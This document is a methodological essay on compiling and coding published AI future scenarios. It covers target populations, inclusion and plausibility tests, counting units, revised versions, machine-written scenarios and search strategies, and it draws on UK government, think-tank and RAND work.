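# Building a collection of published AI scenarios: which texts to include, sampling bias and weighting

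## What a collection of AI scenarios can show, and how sampling distorts it

An AI scenario is a text, or part of one, that describes a connected course of events or a future state of the world in which AI plays a main part. Government offices write them to test policies, and research institutes write them to inform or to warn. Novelists were writing them long before either. A researcher can gather these texts, record the same few variables for each, and see which kinds of future appear often and which never appear. The missing futures are of particular interest because probably nobody has prepared for a future that nobody has described. But this finding is also the most prone to error, because it depends on which texts the researcher gathered. Few people have written about this problem for AI, so much of the method has to come from neighbouring fields, especially climate research.

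### Ten scenarios and an empty cell

In an invented example, a researcher gathers ten scenarios from reports that think tanks and government offices published in English between 2023 and 2026. She records whether AI progress in each is fast or slow, and whether a few actors or many control the most advanced systems. None of the ten combines fast progress with dispersed control. She then adds five entries from a public writing contest, and two of them have that combination.

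| Progress | Control | Ten reports | Reports plus five contest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Concentrated | 5 | 6 |
| Fast | Dispersed | 0 | 2 |
| Slow | Concentrated | 2 | 3 |
| Slow | Dispersed | 3 | 4 |

The texts she has gathered and coded are her *collection*, which some researchers call a corpus. The *target population* is the full set of scenarios she wants the collection to represent, and she has to name it before she can interpret the empty cell. If it is English-language institutional reports, the contest entries fall outside it and her first finding may well be correct. Ten reports are too few, however, to represent everything published on the future of AI.

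Her *sampling frame* is the list or search route from which she drew the texts, here the publication pages of a couple of dozen institutes. Contest entries do not appear on those pages, so a more careful search there would not have found them. Her *inclusion rule* is the written test that decides whether a text enters the collection, such as a minimum length or a narrative with dates. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for policymakers, defines scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures". If she used that definition as her inclusion rule, most short stories would fail the "evidence informed" requirement, and the rule might exclude the only texts in the cell.

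*Coding* means recording each scenario's values on a fixed set of variables, and a change of coding can fill or empty a cell even when the texts stay the same. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts five scenarios on nearly the same two variables as the invented example. It counts development as centralised if a single dominant actor controls it and as decentralised if several actors compete. The UK Government Office for Science uses a five-point scale for distribution and gives its lowest score to a world in which two US companies hold nearly all of the market. A coder who followed the think tank's wording could classify that world as decentralised, because the two companies are competing actors. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concede in *Advanced AI*, the paper version of the think tank's scenarios, that the two dimensions lack precise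 definitions and that the placement of each scenario is approximate. "Slow" is also imprecise, since the lowest capability score in the UK set still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

Suppose that four of the five reports on fast, concentrated progress came from people who share a funder and comment on each other's drafts. Such a group is a *source community*, and its scenarios are not independent. For example, the Centre for Future Generations reports in its account of its methods that its team took part in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group in which researchers from several organisations criticised each other's scenario work. The team also took feedback from members of the AI Futures Project, whose own scenario, *AI 2027*, supplied upper bounds for the team's estimates of computing power. Sharing work in this way is sensible when drafting scenarios,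 but it means that the two projects do not count as two separate opinions.

A *gap* is a combination of values that no scenario in the collection shows. An *apparent gap* results from how the researcher gathered the texts, and would shrink or vanish if she gathered them differently. The combination of fast and dispersed was a gap when the collection had ten texts. Two of the five contest entries she then added had that combination, so the gap was only apparent, at least for a target population that includes contests. One text is enough to prove that somebody has described a future, but proving that nobody has would require checking every text in the target population. The share of fast and dispersed scenarios in her collection, now two in fifteen, does not show how common they are elsewhere, because five entries from another contest could have included none or five.

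The empty cell in the example also appears in a published set of scenarios. The Government Office for Science scores its scenarios from 1 to 5 on capability and on distribution. Slow Burn gets 1 and 3, Open Frontier 1 and 5, Augmented Growth 3 and 3, Transformation Economy 3 and 1, and Take-Off 5 and 2. None of the five scenarios combines top capability with wide distribution. The Centre for Future Generations added that combination only after circulating a first draft in September 2024. It gave its Takeoff scenario an ending with many developers spread around the world after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had released competitive open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Anyone who had coded the draft might have reported a gap that the finished version filled a few months later.

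### Four reasons for an empty cell

The table cannot reveal why a cell is empty. There are four possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

A future may be missing from the collection because nobody imagined it, in which case the remedy is to ask new people to write scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations reports that its team at first assumed an AI arms race between states would end in acute conflict. Outside experts suggested a long, tense standoff instead, and the published scenario includes both endings. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see the same weakness in AI forecasting generally. They argue that it draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and that historians of technology or econometricians could expose blind spots.

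A scenario may also be missing from the collection because whoever imagined it did not publish it. Companies and ministries have reasons to keep their planning scenarios private, and many drafts are abandoned. Late publication also leaves gaps. The Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 but published it in April 2025, so a researcher who closed her collection at the end of 2024 would have missed it. Searches can't find unpublished scenarios, but researchers can sometimes get them by asking the people who wrote them.

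A future can also be published and still missing from the collection, like the two contest entries. CICERO, a climate institute in Oslo, raises this problem for the scenario database of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summary statistics leave out any scenario that nobody submitted. The same can happen within a single document. The Government Office for Science grants in its limitations section that high capability could coexist with low adoption, for instance if legal or cultural barriers hold, but none of its five narratives describes that future. A coder who reads only the narratives will record it as missing, unlike one whose inclusion rule admits a two-sentence sketch. A wider search or a looser inclusion rule would fill such gaps.

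The remaining explanation for a missing future is that authors considered it and judged it impossible or dull. Such judgements are visible in the scenarios from the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations because both used morphological analysis, which lists every combination of a few uncertain factors and then removes some. For its 2023 set, the Government Office for Science took five factors with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations, and removed 19 as implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the other 13 and kept the five they found most diverse and informative, dropping eight coherent futures. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations, and discarded those its team found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, the team left out a world with powerful open-weight models and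 no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable.

The results should label impossible combinations separately from dull ones. A researcher can rule out an impossible combination if the argument against it holds, but a dull one could still happen. Other people do not always accept these arguments. The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it judged that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the gains from such automation. Open Frontier, a scenario in the UK set, comes close to that world. In it, AI progress slows and AI research is not fully automated, yet the world splits into US-led and Chinese-led spheres, with export controls and escalating state cyberwarfare.

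A researcher can sort these cases only because both teams published at least part of what they discarded. Short stories and forum posts rarely come with such a record, so for most empty cells the researcher will have to treat all four explanations as possible.

### Why random sampling is unavailable

The usual way to avoid a biased selection is to draw at random from a full list. Suppose that one tenth of all AI scenarios described fast progress under dispersed control. Ten random draws would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.9 to the tenth power), and thirty draws about a 4 per cent chance. With a random sample, we could therefore calculate how strongly an empty cell suggests that scenarios of that kind are rare.

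The calculation requires every scenario in the target population to have the same chance of selection. Ensuring that would take a complete list of them, which nobody has. AI scenarios appear in government reports, appendices, personal blogs and story anthologies, in many languages, often under titles that don't include the word "scenario". Which texts belonged on the list would also depend on the inclusion rule. The calculation also requires independent draws, but scenarios from the same source community are not independent. If the ten reports came from four groups, and everyone within a group described the same future, the chance of missing the cell would be 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent.

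A researcher can still draw a random sample from a partial list, such as all posts with a given tag on one forum, but the results apply only to the posts on that list.

Without a full list to sample from, a collection of AI scenarios is what climate researchers call an *ensemble of opportunity*, a set of results that happened to be available. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) describes the sampling in such ensembles as "neither systematic nor random". A second collection could give a different answer even if nobody had learned anything new, and the range of results in either is probably narrower than the true range of uncertainty.

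Giving some scenarios more weight than others cannot fill an empty cell, because there is nothing in it to weight. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, by Beath, Smith and colleagues, gives the same warning about its own method for weighting climate scenarios. Some of the gaps may come from how the scenarios were collected, as Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* argues about the variety missing from the IPCC's set. Researchers can reduce that part of the problem, mainly by drawing on more than one kind of source.

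### The main kinds of source

Reports usually present decision-makers with a few contrasting futures, such as the four in *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's Policy Horizons. Forum posts come from communities whose members read and answer one another. A project can take its view of possible AI paths from one such community, as *AI Alternative Futures*, a graduate student's call for survey participants, shows. Contest entries answer a brief, so the organisers decide part of the scenario before anyone starts writing. Fiction has the longest history of the five, and Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that it shapes how the public imagines thinking machines. An English search misses most texts in other languages, whatever future they describe.

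### What rests on the map

The Government Office for Science says that UK departments used its 2023 set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and the office offers its 2026 set as a shared baseline for the whole government. A future missing from the set goes untested unless a department thinks of it independently. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those for which preparation is inadequate. To follow that advice, planners need some idea of which futures have received no attention, and a map of published scenarios is an obvious place to look.

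Such maps also influence what people write and fund next. The Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth to its 2026 set because it wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and placed its outlook on a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. The chart sorts opinions, not scenarios, but a funder could use a chart of scenarios in the same way to find what is missing and pay for it.

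If the gap isn't real, some of that money pays for a scenario that a contest entrant or a novelist has already written. A planner can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a filled cell needs no more work. In the invented example, two contest entries fill the cell, but they may contain nothing that a finance ministry could use. A planner who saw the full table and moved on would then be as unprepared as before.

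## Deciding which texts count and what to count

The researcher has to choose a target population before she searches, and that choice determines whether the two contest entries in the invented example belong in the collection. Four possible populations are worth comparing, because each requires a different collection and gives an empty cell a different meaning.

### Four target populations

The widest population is every AI future that anyone has published, whether in a novel or a three-sentence forum comment. With this population, an empty cell supports the strong claim that nobody has described such a future, but a single overlooked blog post can refute it.

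A narrower option is to include only futures that specialists take seriously. Searching academic journals would miss most of these. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) appear mainly in blogs, forums, prediction platforms and independently published analyses. Instead of relying on journal publication, the researcher could require that two specialists outside the author's organisation have responded to the text at length, although this would exclude a good scenario too recent to have drawn such responses.

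A ministry would care more about the futures that reach decision-makers. The UK government's set belongs here, as do the four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which the organisation offers as a baseline for later analysis, and those in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026). Evidence of use, such as testimony or a citation in a policy paper, is a better rule for inclusion than the type of publisher, which is a poor guide to who reads a text. A rule that admitted only official publications would leave out all the work of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, even though its executive director testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

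The public encounters AI futures in films, novels and the news, often in summary. When the AI Futures Project released its essay *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) condensed the argument for a slower route to superintelligence into a few bullet points. More people probably read summaries like that than the essay. If a collection is meant to represent the futures the public encounters, the news item may be the right text to code.

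| Target population | Where to look | What an empty cell would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Anything published | Every kind of source, in every language | Probably nobody has described this future |
| Taken seriously by specialists | Research institutes, blogs, forums | Specialists have overlooked or dismissed it |
| Reaching decision-makers | Official reports, testimony, briefings | Policies may go untested against it |
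| Met by the public | Film, fiction, news | Most people have never come across it |

If the researcher has time, she can gather texts for the widest population, tag each text with the narrower populations it belongs to, and draw a separate map for each population. The cell that the contest entries fill on the first map would then be empty on the decision-makers' map, which is the one the finance ministry needs.

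### What a plausibility test removes

Compilers tend to add a test of plausibility, whatever the population. *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, a list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, generally admits a work if the compilers judge that it contains enough that is "plausible or correctly evocative" to be worth considering. This rule allows exceptions and relies on the compilers' judgment. The "correctly evocative" criterion admits an impossible story that conveys a sound intuition, but the compilers can apply it only if they already know which intuitions about the future are sound. They describe their ratings of the works, which take realism into account, as "very rough and probably not consistent".

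A forum user who brainstormed a list of dozens of AI futures set a different rule. Readers could suggest more, and the user would add any that did not substantially overlap with an existing item and that had, by the user's own estimate, at least a 0.01 per cent chance of happening.

The overlap condition excludes any second text about the same future, so the list can show the range of futures but not how often people describe each one. The list also depends on how finely the compiler divides futures. One reader suggested an AI that discovers exotic physics and leaves humanity alone, and the compiler replied that an existing item already covered it. After another reader suggested much the same thing, the compiler made it a separate item.

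Even with its low limit, the probability condition penalises detail. If each of ten events has a 40 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten happening is about 0.0105 per cent, and an eleventh such event takes it below the limit. The AI Futures Project made *AI 2027* as concrete and quantitative as it could. Read literally, the scenario would almost certainly fail the test, while a three-sentence summary of it could pass.

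Such tests are a particular problem for a gap map, because the futures a compiler finds implausible are often the surprising ones the map is meant to reveal. One reader of the forum list suggested that a small group might align the first powerful AI to its own interests and then either rule the world or kill everyone else. The compiler added the first outcome but left out the second, judging that people able to build such a system were too unlikely to kill everyone else. Anyone who later used the list to look for missing futures could have reported deliberate extermination by a small group as a gap, even though a reader had described it in the comments.

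Suppose compilers reject 10 per cent of familiar futures as implausible but 70 per cent of surprising ones. If a cell holds two surprising texts and the compilers judge each separately, they will reject both and leave the cell empty about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Expert judgement is of limited help in deciding which scenarios are plausible. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first version of the UK set, calls a scenario plausible if the experts consulted "generally felt" that it could happen. Consulting more than 70 experts gives a firmer basis than one person's hunch, but this test still excludes a future that only a minority of them can defend. Expert opinion also changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date experts gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys taken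 a year apart. A scenario that places such machines in the 2040s could therefore have seemed ordinary only a year after it looked far-fetched.

There are still reasons to use some kind of plausibility test. One reader suggested that we live in a simulation whose laws forbid AGI. If that is the only text in the cell for "no advanced AI", the entry doesn't help a planner. Coding also takes time, and a researcher who includes every text will spend much of that time on jokes. If the target population is the futures that specialists take seriously, plausibility is almost part of the definition.

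For a gap map, recording each scenario's plausibility is better than filtering on it. The researcher would exclude only texts whose own events contradict one another, and ask named raters who did not gather the texts to score the rest for plausibility. She could then publish the map with and without the low-scoring scenarios. This takes more work than filtering, but readers who disagree with the raters can disregard their scores.

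### Borderline texts

It is often unclear whether a text describes a connected course of events or a future state of the world. A practical test is whether a coder can place the text in a cell. In the invented example, this means the coder can tell from the text both how fast AI progresses and who controls it.

Most forecasts without a story do not qualify as scenarios. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its estimates of when AI will automate coding. Those estimates cover speed but not control, and they don't connect events. The group's January 2026 invitation to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion comes closer to describing a state of the world, but it also omits control. Forecasts like these belong in a separate file, where they can help explain the dates in scenarios.

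The collection should include stories without dates, because requiring dates would mostly select for authors who like forecasting. A coder can record the year as missing and can often still tell that, for example, a takeover happens within weeks. Dates are also less firm than they look. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that its authors don't know exactly when AGI will arrive and that 2027 was only their single most likely year when it was published.

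A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about. Only threat models written as stories qualify, which excludes those that are lists of weaknesses. The title of a 2025 piece from the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, indicates both a course of events and an outcome. The word "could" is no reason to exclude it, since the Government Office for Science doesn't claim that its scenarios will happen either.

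War games are harder to classify because no single author decides how the story goes. The AI Futures Project offers to run a tabletop exercise for other groups, and each run can end differently. Because the runs share a starting point and rules, the researcher should enter them as different endings of a single scenario. A record of what the players did and what happened as a result counts as a scenario, but a list of lessons learned does not. The same distinction applies to workshop reports such as *AI National Security Scenarios*, which has an appendix summarising the participants' discussion. Its contents may not reflect every participant's views, but this doesn't rule out including a scenario from it, since a scenario can enter the collection even if nobody believes it.

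Some essays contain only a single paragraph of scenario. Sarma and colleagues sketch a future in which AI progress stagnates, perhaps because of a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash, and attention moves from AGI to ordinary innovation policy. They say that they do not develop it. The definition allows a scenario to be part of a text, so the paragraph qualifies in principle, but a coder can tell from it how fast AI progresses and not who is in control. It would count in a tally of slow futures but not in the two-way table, which needs both variables. If a sketch specifies both, the researcher should include it and record its length, so that readers can see which cells contain nothing longer than a paragraph.

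*AI 2027* states that it is not a recommendation, whereas *Plan A*, Axios reports, recommends an international deal and a verified slowdown between the US and China. Excluding recommendations would remove hopeful futures in particular. The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely benign scenarios out of its first set, because it wanted futures without new government action and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require some. It put a vision of a positive future in a separate chapter. If hopeful authors write plans and worried authors write scenarios, a collection without plans will understate how often published work describes good futures. A plan that narrates what happens when people follow it should therefore be included and tagged as a recommendation.

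### Documents, scenarios and endings

After choosing the texts, the researcher has to decide whether to count documents, scenarios or endings. *AI 2027* tells one story with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The Centre for Future Generations offers five scenarios with two endings each. The 2026 UK set has five scenarios without alternative endings, and the 2025 version had another five. The table counts these sources each way, first with only the 2026 UK set and then with both UK sets.

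| What counts as one | *AI 2027* | Centre for Future Generations | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document (2026 UK set only) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) |
| Scenario (2026 UK set only) | 1 (9%) | 5 (45%) | 5 (45%) |
| Ending (2026 UK set only) | 2 (12%) | 10 (59%) | 5 (29%) |
| Document (both UK sets) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) | 2 (50%) |
| Scenario (both UK sets) | 1 (6%) | 5 (31%) | 10 (63%) |
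| Ending (both UK sets) | 2 (9%) | 10 (45%) | 10 (45%) |

*AI 2027* makes up a third of the collection or 6 per cent of it, depending on what is counted. The UK share ranges from 29 to 63 per cent, which affects the findings because every UK scenario leaves out new action by the UK government by design. A researcher who counted scenarios and included both sets could report that the British government does nothing new in most published futures, when this result would really come from one office's drafting rule.

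The ending is the right unit to count when looking for gaps. In Plateau, one of the scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a leading company gambles in 2027 on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors pull out. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and hackers exploit that model after a research collective breaks its safeguards. A coder who gave Plateau a single set of values would leave out one of these endings. The Takeoff ending with many developers around the world could be left out in the same way.

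Counting each ending separately is a poor way to measure how common a feature is, though, because two endings of one story share most of their text and assumptions. The two endings of Plateau are identical until mid-2027. The researcher can instead count each document once and divide that count equally among its endings. Each ending of *AI 2027* then counts as a half, each ending from the Centre for Future Generations as a tenth, and each 2026 UK scenario as a fifth. This works if a document means one work by one author or team, so an anthology by twenty independent writers should count as twenty documents.

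Equal counting gives a team that explored ten futures no more weight than one that explored two. But counting endings instead gives more weight to authors who split their work. With only the newer UK set included, the Centre for Future Generations could raise its share of endings from 59 to 74 per cent by adding a third and fourth ending to each story. Publishing the shares under both units lets readers see whether a finding depends on the choice of unit.

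When a work appears in several places, the researcher should count it once and code it from the fullest version, because the copies add no new scenarios. For example, the Centre for Future Generations presents its five scenarios on its website and in a separate file that contains only the scenarios. Someone also posted *AI 2027* to the Effective Altruism Forum as a link with a summary.

### Revised versions

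The Government Office for Science rewrote every scenario from its 2025 report for the 2026 one and changed several of them in substance. That is a reason to keep both reports in the collection, although the UK government describes the second as an updated version of the first, which suggests replacing the old with the new. The capability score fell from 3 out of 5 in AI 'Wild West' to 1 in its successor, Open Frontier. The office also merged two of the old scenarios into Take-Off to make room for Augmented Growth.

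One of the two was Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which developers release highly capable but unreliable open-source models. In the 2025 report it scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. No scenario in the 2026 set combines top capability with wide access, or top capability with low use. A researcher who kept only the latest version would therefore see two gaps that the 2025 report fills.

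Keeping both versions as separate documents would count the office twice. The two uses of the collection therefore need different treatment:

- When looking for gaps, keep every version whose coded values differ from the others. Somebody described that future, even if they later dropped it.
- When reporting shares, count the whole family of versions once, using the latest.
- When mapping what decision-makers use now, include only the latest version, unless there is evidence that people still work with an older one.

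An edit that leaves the coded values unchanged, like the note added to *AI 2027*, does not count as a new version. The researcher should still save a dated copy, because web pages can change without notice.

She should also score the versions herself. The office redefined its scales between the two reports, so a 5 in one may not mean the same as a 5 in the other. Even within the 2026 report, Slow Burn gets a 3 for distribution and access in the scenario narrative but a 2 in the annex that compares old and new scenarios.

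Dates can also make it harder to recognise texts from the same family. The first UK report has January 2024 on its cover but came out in April 2025, and the 2026 report refers to it by both dates, so a compiler could enter it twice by mistake. A paper the Government Office for Science published in October 2023, with a range of AI scenarios to 2030, belongs to the same family.

### Machine-written scenarios

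A rule that excluded machine-written text would now exclude serious work. For the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, the lead researcher supplied outlines, large language models from three companies did the primary drafting, and the team checked and revised the drafts over dozens of exchanges. The team found invented citations, outdated facts and repetition, but no sign that the errors biased the analysis in one direction. It also watched for "shared blind spots across models". These are the main worry for a gap map, because if many authors draft with the same few models, their scenarios may leave out the same futures.

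Nobody appears to have measured this for AI scenarios, but three 2026 studies of short fiction give some idea of it. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) took 10,272 published human stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five other models. It then coded all 61,608 stories, human and machine, on 304 features, such as how the plot resolves and how often the story jumps in time. The human stories varied more than the machine stories, which clustered together. On a percentile scale of how rare a story's combination of features was, human stories averaged 0.71 and machine stories 0.49. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since the models worked from a short premise that could have lost whatever made the original unusual.

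Shared prompts could also explain some of the similarity among the machine stories. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, examined this using 51,240 of the same machine stories and 213 of the features. He measured the average distance between stories that two models wrote from the same prompt (D_same) and between stories that they wrote from different but similar prompts (D_matched). His index is (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched, so zero would mean that sharing a prompt makes no difference. The index was 0.409, meaning that stories from the same prompt were about 41 per cent closer. It fell to 0.250 for the 690 prompts that had a very similar counterpart, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. The analysis included no human stories, so it cannot show that mach ine stories are more alike than human ones. It does show that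 giving several models the same brief is a poor way to get independent scenarios.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked for the stage of training at which variety disappears. They took human stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop project and a public website, cut them off at four points, and had four successive versions of one model continue them. For the *New Yorker* stories, the raw model's continuations moved between topics 8 per cent less unevenly than the human text. After the first stage of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the gap was 15.1 per cent. By the final version, the differences in style between the three sources had shrunk by more than 90 per cent. The study tested one model family on fiction, so it is weak evidence about policy scenarios. But if the effect carries over, machine drafting could make texts from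 unconnected authors look as if they came from one source community.

The low cost of machine-written stories is a more immediate problem. Russell and colleagues spent about $4,400 on generating 51,336 of them and coding their whole collection, or less than nine cents a story. At that price, anyone could spend under $50 to generate a story for each of the 512 combinations that the Centre for Future Generations started from. A map that included such stories would be uninformative because every cell would be filled.

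A workable rule is to include a machine-written scenario if a named person or organisation has published it and takes responsibility for it, as the RAND team does. The researcher should exclude texts she generated herself and bulk outputs that nobody has selected. She should also record which models were used for each scenario and treat scenarios generated from one prompt as a single source.

The rule depends on disclosure, which is patchy. The Government Office for Science labelled the machine-written passages in its first set, but many novelists do not label theirs. Russell and colleagues cite a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon in which a detector flagged nearly 20 per cent as largely machine-written. For fiction especially, "no disclosure" has to be coded separately from "human".

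## Finding the texts and estimating how many were missed

Once the researcher has an inclusion rule, she can look for texts by searching scholarly databases, browsing the websites of institutes and governments, going through forum tags, following references, asking experts or publishing an open call. Nobody appears to have compared these methods for finding AI scenarios. The closest evidence comes from reviews of related material, such as papers that use scenarios as a research method and published lists of AI risks.

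### Scholarly databases

Database searches are the easiest to document and repeat. For *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that used scenarios to explore the future effects of a new technology. They searched titles and abstracts in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) digital library for a dozen phrases such as "speculative design" and "what-if scenario". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which covers large-scale harm from AI, draws on the databases Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein.

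| Stage | Scenarios in computing | Systemic AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | 555 | 1,781 |
| Left after removing duplicates | not given | 1,452 |
| Full texts checked | 119 | 112 |
| Kept | 59 | 86 |

Only 21 of the 59 computing papers were mainly about AI. Much of what the team discarded used the same words for something else, such as "scenario-based", which often referred to the test conditions for a self-driving car.

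This kind of search misses short and informal work even within its own field. Barnett and colleagues excluded 167 records because they were not full-length papers, though they acknowledge that many were extended abstracts that would otherwise have been relevant. They also excluded technologies that were entirely fictional in spring 2025, such as devices that manipulate time. Applying that rule strictly to AI could exclude every scenario about superintelligence.

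The clearest sign that a search has missed something is a known text that fails to turn up. Barnett and colleagues noticed that the ACM library lacked the 2024 papers from a conference on AI, ethics and society, so they searched the conference's own page, found four more records and kept two. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a similar check into *The AI Risk Repository*, their review of published lists of AI risks. Software ranked their search results by likely relevance, and they named four key papers that had to appear before they would stop reading. Three appeared, but the software had put the fourth several thousand records further down, which the team blamed on a bug. When they switched to a different ranking model, the paper came up within the first two records.

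A scholarly database would miss some of the most influential AI scenarios. *AI 2027* is a website. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the investment research firm Citrini Research, appeared on the newsletter platform Substack on 22 February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In this scenario, AI agents replace much of white-collar work and consumer spending collapses. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the post helped cause a fall in the stock market that week. A gap map needs texts like this one because its sole purpose, according to Citrini's introduction as reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, was to model a scenario that had been "relatively underexplored".

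Both scenarios came out after the two reviews had finished searching, but repeating the same searches today would still miss them. The ACM library holds computing papers, and the systemic-risk team excluded blogs and websites because it wanted to know what academics thought.

### Websites and forums

The researcher can find some of these texts by browsing the publication pages of institutes and government offices. This works well for official reports, including their annexes and earlier versions, but it misses any organisation not on her list. A list of AI institutes and ministries would lead her to the UK government's scenarios and probably to *AI 2027*, but is unlikely to lead her to a finance newsletter. She will notice the omission only when another search method finds a scenario from an unexpected publisher. She should then add similar publishers, in this case other investment firms,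 and browse again.

Forum users tag posts by topic, so a search of the AI forecasting tag misses posts that users filed under economics or fiction, or did not tag at all. It also misses comments, and readers sometimes describe a future only there, such as one in which a small group deliberately kills everyone else. To measure how many posts the search misses, the researcher can read a random sample of posts without the tag. Suppose the forum published 5,000 such posts in the study period, and a sample of 200 contains four scenarios. Posts without the tag then contain about 100 scenarios in total.

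Social networks are harder to search. Fortune reports that an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, which urged white-collar workers to be afraid, had 85 million views on X. It may not qualify as a scenario, but a researcher using only a list of institutes and a forum tag would have missed it. A news search could have found it, because Fortune published an adapted version.

### References, experts and open calls

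Following references means checking what each text cites and which later works cite it. This can lead from formal publications to informal ones. The RAND report's reference list, for example, includes posts on the forums LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum. Because so little of this literature is in journals, Sarma and colleagues relied on their own expertise to cover the main work rather than attempting a systematic review. The weakness of following references is that authors tend to cite people they already read. The researcher can test for this by starting from texts in different fields. If the references in a finance newsletter and those in a government report never lead to the same work, there may well be other groups of authors that she would not find from either.

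Experts can name texts that no search term would find. Slattery and colleagues sent their preliminary list to the listed authors and other experts and asked what was missing. They have since taken suggestions from authors and experts, and through a public form on their website. The form is a kind of open call, but they do not report its results separately.

| Route | Records | Kept | Share kept |
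|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 13,171 | 21 | 0.2% |
| References and early advice from experts | 4,192 | 22 | 0.5% |
| Later recommendations, including the public form | 122 | 31 | 25% |

Searching databases alone would have given the team 21 of the 43 documents in its first version. References supplied another 13, and experts supplied nine. The later recommendations are weaker evidence that the search missed documents, because some of the recommended documents may not have existed when the team searched in April 2024.

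The share of recommended documents that qualified also fell over time, from 22 of the 44 suggested up to March 2025 to 9 of the next 78. This could mean that the collection was nearly complete, or that the people making later suggestions knew less about the inclusion rule.

Experts tend to recommend work by people they know, and asking authors already on the list for recommendations makes this bias worse. An open call can reach people outside these networks, but only if they hear about it and reply. A researcher who publishes a call should ask each contributor where they saw it. If they all name the same forum, the call has found little that a search of that forum would have missed.

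### Search terms as a hidden inclusion rule

Search terms act as a first inclusion rule, perhaps an unintended one, because the researcher never assesses a text that matches none of them. "AGI", "superintelligence", "automation" and "future of work" all seem suitable for finding AI scenarios, but they find different authors. Forecasters and people close to the AI companies tend to write about AGI, and those who worry about losing control of AI write about superintelligence. "Automation" finds economists and many engineers, while "future of work" finds labour researchers, consultancies and bodies like the World Economic Forum. Citrini's title contains none of these four terms, nor "AI" or "scenario".

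The search term a researcher chooses also affects which futures she finds. People writing about AGI usually focus on very capable AI, while those writing about the future of work often assume that most people will still have jobs. If she searched only for "AGI", she would probably fill the table cells for fast progress, leave those for slow progress nearly empty, and report slow progress as a neglected future.

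Published reviews give some idea of how much a search for a single term can miss. Of the 74 documents in Slattery and colleagues' collection, only four were specifically about AGI, while 13 were about large language models and 27 did not define the type of AI. Barnett and colleagues prefer the term "scenario building", but it was the main term in just two of their 59 papers, while "speculative design" was the main term in 33. Their dozen search phrases did not include "scenario planning" or "design fiction", so their search would have missed a paper that used only those terms.

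Borrowing search terms from a review with a different purpose is risky. The systemic-risk review used 15 search phrases about the scale of AI's effects, and all but "societal impact" contain "risk", "harm" or "crisis". Those phrases suit a review of risks, but a researcher who reused them to search for scenarios would find few hopeful ones.

The same team compared two versions of its search, one that accepted words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere in a record and one that required them as a phrase. In samples of up to 200 results from each database, 13.4 per cent of the first version's results were relevant and 24.8 per cent of the second's, so the team chose the second. This kind of test measures how much irrelevant material a search returns, but not how many relevant texts both versions missed. The team acknowledges that its keywords, which it drew from a brief and unstructured reading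 of the literature, may have left some out.

For a gap map, it is more useful to run each search term separately and count the qualifying texts that only it finds. If "future of work" finds ten such texts, the researcher should try more terms from that field, such as "labour market" or "job loss". Searching in other languages takes more than translating the terms, because authors elsewhere may divide the subject differently.

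### Estimating how many texts remain unseen

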